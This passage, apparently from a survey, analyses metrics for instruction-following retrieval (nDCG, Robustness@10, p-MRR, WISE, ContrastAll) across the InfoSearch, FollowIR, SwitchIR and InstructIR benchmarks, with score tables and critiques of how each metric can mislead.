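*Beyond Content Relevance* removes the differences between benchmarks by calculating all of these scores on InfoSearch. The first two columns below use the rankings with the instruction:

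| Model | nDCG@10 | Robustness@10 | p-MRR | WISE | SICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | 38.4 | 17.5 | +30.4 | −29.8 | 2.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 64.3 | 41.8 | +4.0 | −16.3 | 2.8 |
| GritLM | 66.2 | 44.2 | −4.3 | −11.1 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (point-wise) | 58.4 | 38.0 | −2.3 | +4.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 53.0 | +15.0 | +33.5 | 32.1 |

INSTRUCTOR-XL has twice GPT-4o's p-MRR but the worst result in the table on every other score. It seems to be a real case of the disrupted ranker. When InfoSearch's instructions concerned length, each query had three suitable documents, and INSTRUCTOR-XL put one of them first 74% of the time with the query alone. If adding the instruction had changed nothing, the document that matched it would have come first about 25% of the time. It came first only 12% of the time. The added text made the ranking worse, but p-MRR increases when documents fall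 in the ranking.

*Beyond Content Relevance* also doesn't make clear which documents' ranks the p-MRR column measures. In one of its examples, a relevant document rises from tenth to fifth and the score is −0.5. If the column measures the documents that users want, following the instruction well would lower the score. Mistral-7B-Instruct's result as a bi-encoder fits this reading. The instruction improved the right document's average rank from 236 to 153, but p-MRR was −32.4. These figures therefore aren't a fair test of p-MRR as used in FollowIR, where it measures documents that should fall in rank.

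Even GPT-4o's good results are hard to interpret without a baseline. Most InfoSearch queries have two or three instructions. By the formulas, a ranker that ignored them but always put the suitable documents at the top would score about 75 on average nDCG and about 54 on Robustness. GPT-4o scored 74.2 and 53.0, so neither score shows that it used the instructions. Its WISE score of 33.5 does show this, because a ranker that ignored the instructions would score 0.

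### High p-MRR without a reversal

Wu and Zhang compared p-MRR on FollowIR with success on SwitchIR's Relational Flips, where the opposite instruction calls for the opposite order. The table adds two of their other scores. ParaAll is the share of requests for which a model ranks the right document first under both wordings. ContrastAll also requires success on the opposite request.

| Model | FollowIR p-MRR | FlipBoth | ParaAll | ContrastAll |
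|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 12.8 | 0.147 | 0.403 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 10.3 | 0.142 | 0.391 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 7.9 | 0.255 | 0.376 | 0.020 |
| GritLM | 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.442 | 0.032 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.0 | 0.229 | 0.437 | 0.045 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Instruction-blind (calculated) | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

Promptriever has the highest p-MRR but a ContrastAll of 0. Both scores can be accurate, because following conditions on what a document includes is a different skill from reversing a relation. Such conditions are close to FollowIR's edits, and Promptriever got every group right in SwitchIR's Explicit Filtering category, which tests them.

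We also shouldn't conclude that E5-Mistral follows directions better than Promptriever. Both score below chance on ContrastAll, and the gap between them is only 4.5 percentage points. E5-Mistral's p-MRR of 0.0 also differs from the −3.5 in the original FollowIR results.

ParaAll makes the retrievers look better than ContrastAll does. All five beat random guessing on ParaAll, but a ranker that ignored the instruction would beat all five, because it would be right on every wording of whichever request matched its fixed order.

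A small scoring rule, such as how ties are counted, can change a result a lot. BM25 scored 0 on Relational Flips even for PairAcc, the average accuracy over the two main instructions, although always preferring the same document would score 0.5. The two documents contain nearly the same words, so BM25 presumably gave them equal scores, which Wu and Zhang count as errors.

### Where worst-case scoring came from

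Judging a group of related examples by its worst result predates these search benchmarks. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to a test example that usually change the right answer. A model can get credit for a set only if it answers every version correctly. This prevents it from scoring well with a shortcut that works on the original example but fails on the edited versions.

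RoMQA, a 2022 question-answering benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, applies a similar idea to questions with many answers. It groups questions with related conditions and measures the worst performance in each group. *KTRL+F* (2023), by some of the researchers who later built InstructIR, adapted worst-case scoring to searches within a document. It groups queries about the same news article and averages the lowest score from each group. Oh and colleagues credit both benchmarks with inspiring Robustness@10, which instead groups users by their query.

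ContrastAll and Robustness are closely related mathematically. If each result $c(i)$ is either 0 or 1, then

$$\min_i c(i)=\prod_i c(i),$$

so requiring every answer to be right is the same as taking the lowest score. Robustness takes the lowest nDCG instead.

### Why a minimum falls as groups grow

Adding a user to a group can lower the group's minimum but can never raise it. Suppose that a retriever puts the right document first for 90% of users and misses the top ten for the rest. If the misses are independent, a group of $m$ users has no misses with probability $0.9^m$, so this is also the expected Robustness:

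| Users per query | Average nDCG@10 | Expected Robustness@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 81 |
| 5 | 90 | 59 |
| 8 | 90 | 43 |
| 10 | 90 | 35 |

The retriever is equally good in every row. Robustness on InfoSearch, which has two or three instructions per query, therefore can't be compared directly with Robustness on InstructIR, which averages almost eight.

Robustness depends on how failures are distributed across queries as well as on group size. With eight users per query and the same 90% success rate, it could range from 20, if no query had more than one failure, to 90, if all the failures fell on the same tenth of the queries. A change in Robustness may therefore reflect where the failures occur rather than how many there are.

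*Beyond Content Relevance* criticises Robustness for ignoring everything but the lowest score. It compares a group with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a group in which every score is 0.9, and claims that both have the same Robustness. That is a mistake, because the lowest scores are 0.2 and 0.9. The criticism is still sound, because a group with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would have the same Robustness as the first group, although most of its users are served much better.

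### Robustness and rewording

To do well on InstructIR's Robustness score, a model has to change its ranking from user to user, because the users want different passages. The name suggests that a model is steady when the wording changes, and Weller and colleagues interpret it this way when they describe Promptriever's gain of 12.9 points on InstructIR as greater robustness to phrasing. Oh and colleagues tested rewording separately.

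There is better evidence that Promptriever's results stay steady when the prompt changes. Weller and colleagues tried ten general prompts on BEIR, and the standard deviation of nDCG across them averaged 2.8 points for Promptriever, 5.0 for RepLLaMA and 10.6 for BM25. The prompts were not exact paraphrases, but none of them changed which documents were relevant, so a good retriever should give similar results with each.

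A small spread isn't enough on its own, though, because an instruction-blind ranker would have a standard deviation of 0.

### What each score measures

| Score | General quality | Movement | Direction | Steadiness under rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average nDCG@10 | Yes | Only if above the instruction-blind limit | Only if above that limit | No |
| Robustness@10 | For the worst-served user | Only if above the instruction-blind limit | Only if above that limit | Only if the group consists of rewordings |
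| p-MRR | No | Yes, but opposite movements cancel out | One way on FollowIR, both ways on CSFCube | No |
| SICR | No | Yes | Both ways, with no partial credit | No |
| WISE | Partly, by favouring top ranks | Yes | Both ways, with partial credit | No |
| INSTFOL | No | Only in or out of the top 20 | Yes, according to a judge model | No |
| FlipBoth | No | Only if the two documents change places | Both ways | No |
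| ContrastAll | No | Only if the two documents change places | Both ways | Yes |
| Spread of nDCG over rewordings | No | No | No | Yes |

No single score can show whether training on task descriptions carries over to individual preferences. A convincing test would compute average nDCG@10, a two-way p-MRR and ContrastAll on the same queries for both a tuned model and its base model, such as INSTRUCTOR and GTR.

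Average nDCG over a full collection would show whether the instruction disrupts the search. It should appear next to the same ranker's score without the instruction, measured against the documents that are right for the same users. Otherwise a model could seem to serve users well just by finding documents on the right topic.

ContrastAll would then show whether the model puts the right document first for two users with opposite wishes, however the users phrase those wishes. The documents should differ in ways that matter to ordinary users, such as difficulty or format, as well as in the direction of a relation.

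The two-way p-MRR can detect partial progress. Suppose a ranker keeps the children's article first for everyone but moves the scientific paper from third to second when the consultant asks for technical detail. That is a move in the right direction, but it scores 0 on both FlipBoth and ContrastAll, compared with +0.17 on the two-way p-MRR. Weak responses like this were the most common failure on SwitchIR's realistic set. If tuning strengthened the response without reversing the order, p-MRR could show an improvement that ContrastAll would miss.

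InfoSearch comes close to this combination, since it reports five scores on the same data and tests each instruction alongside its reverse. But none of its scores measures whether a model responds the same way when the user rewords the request.
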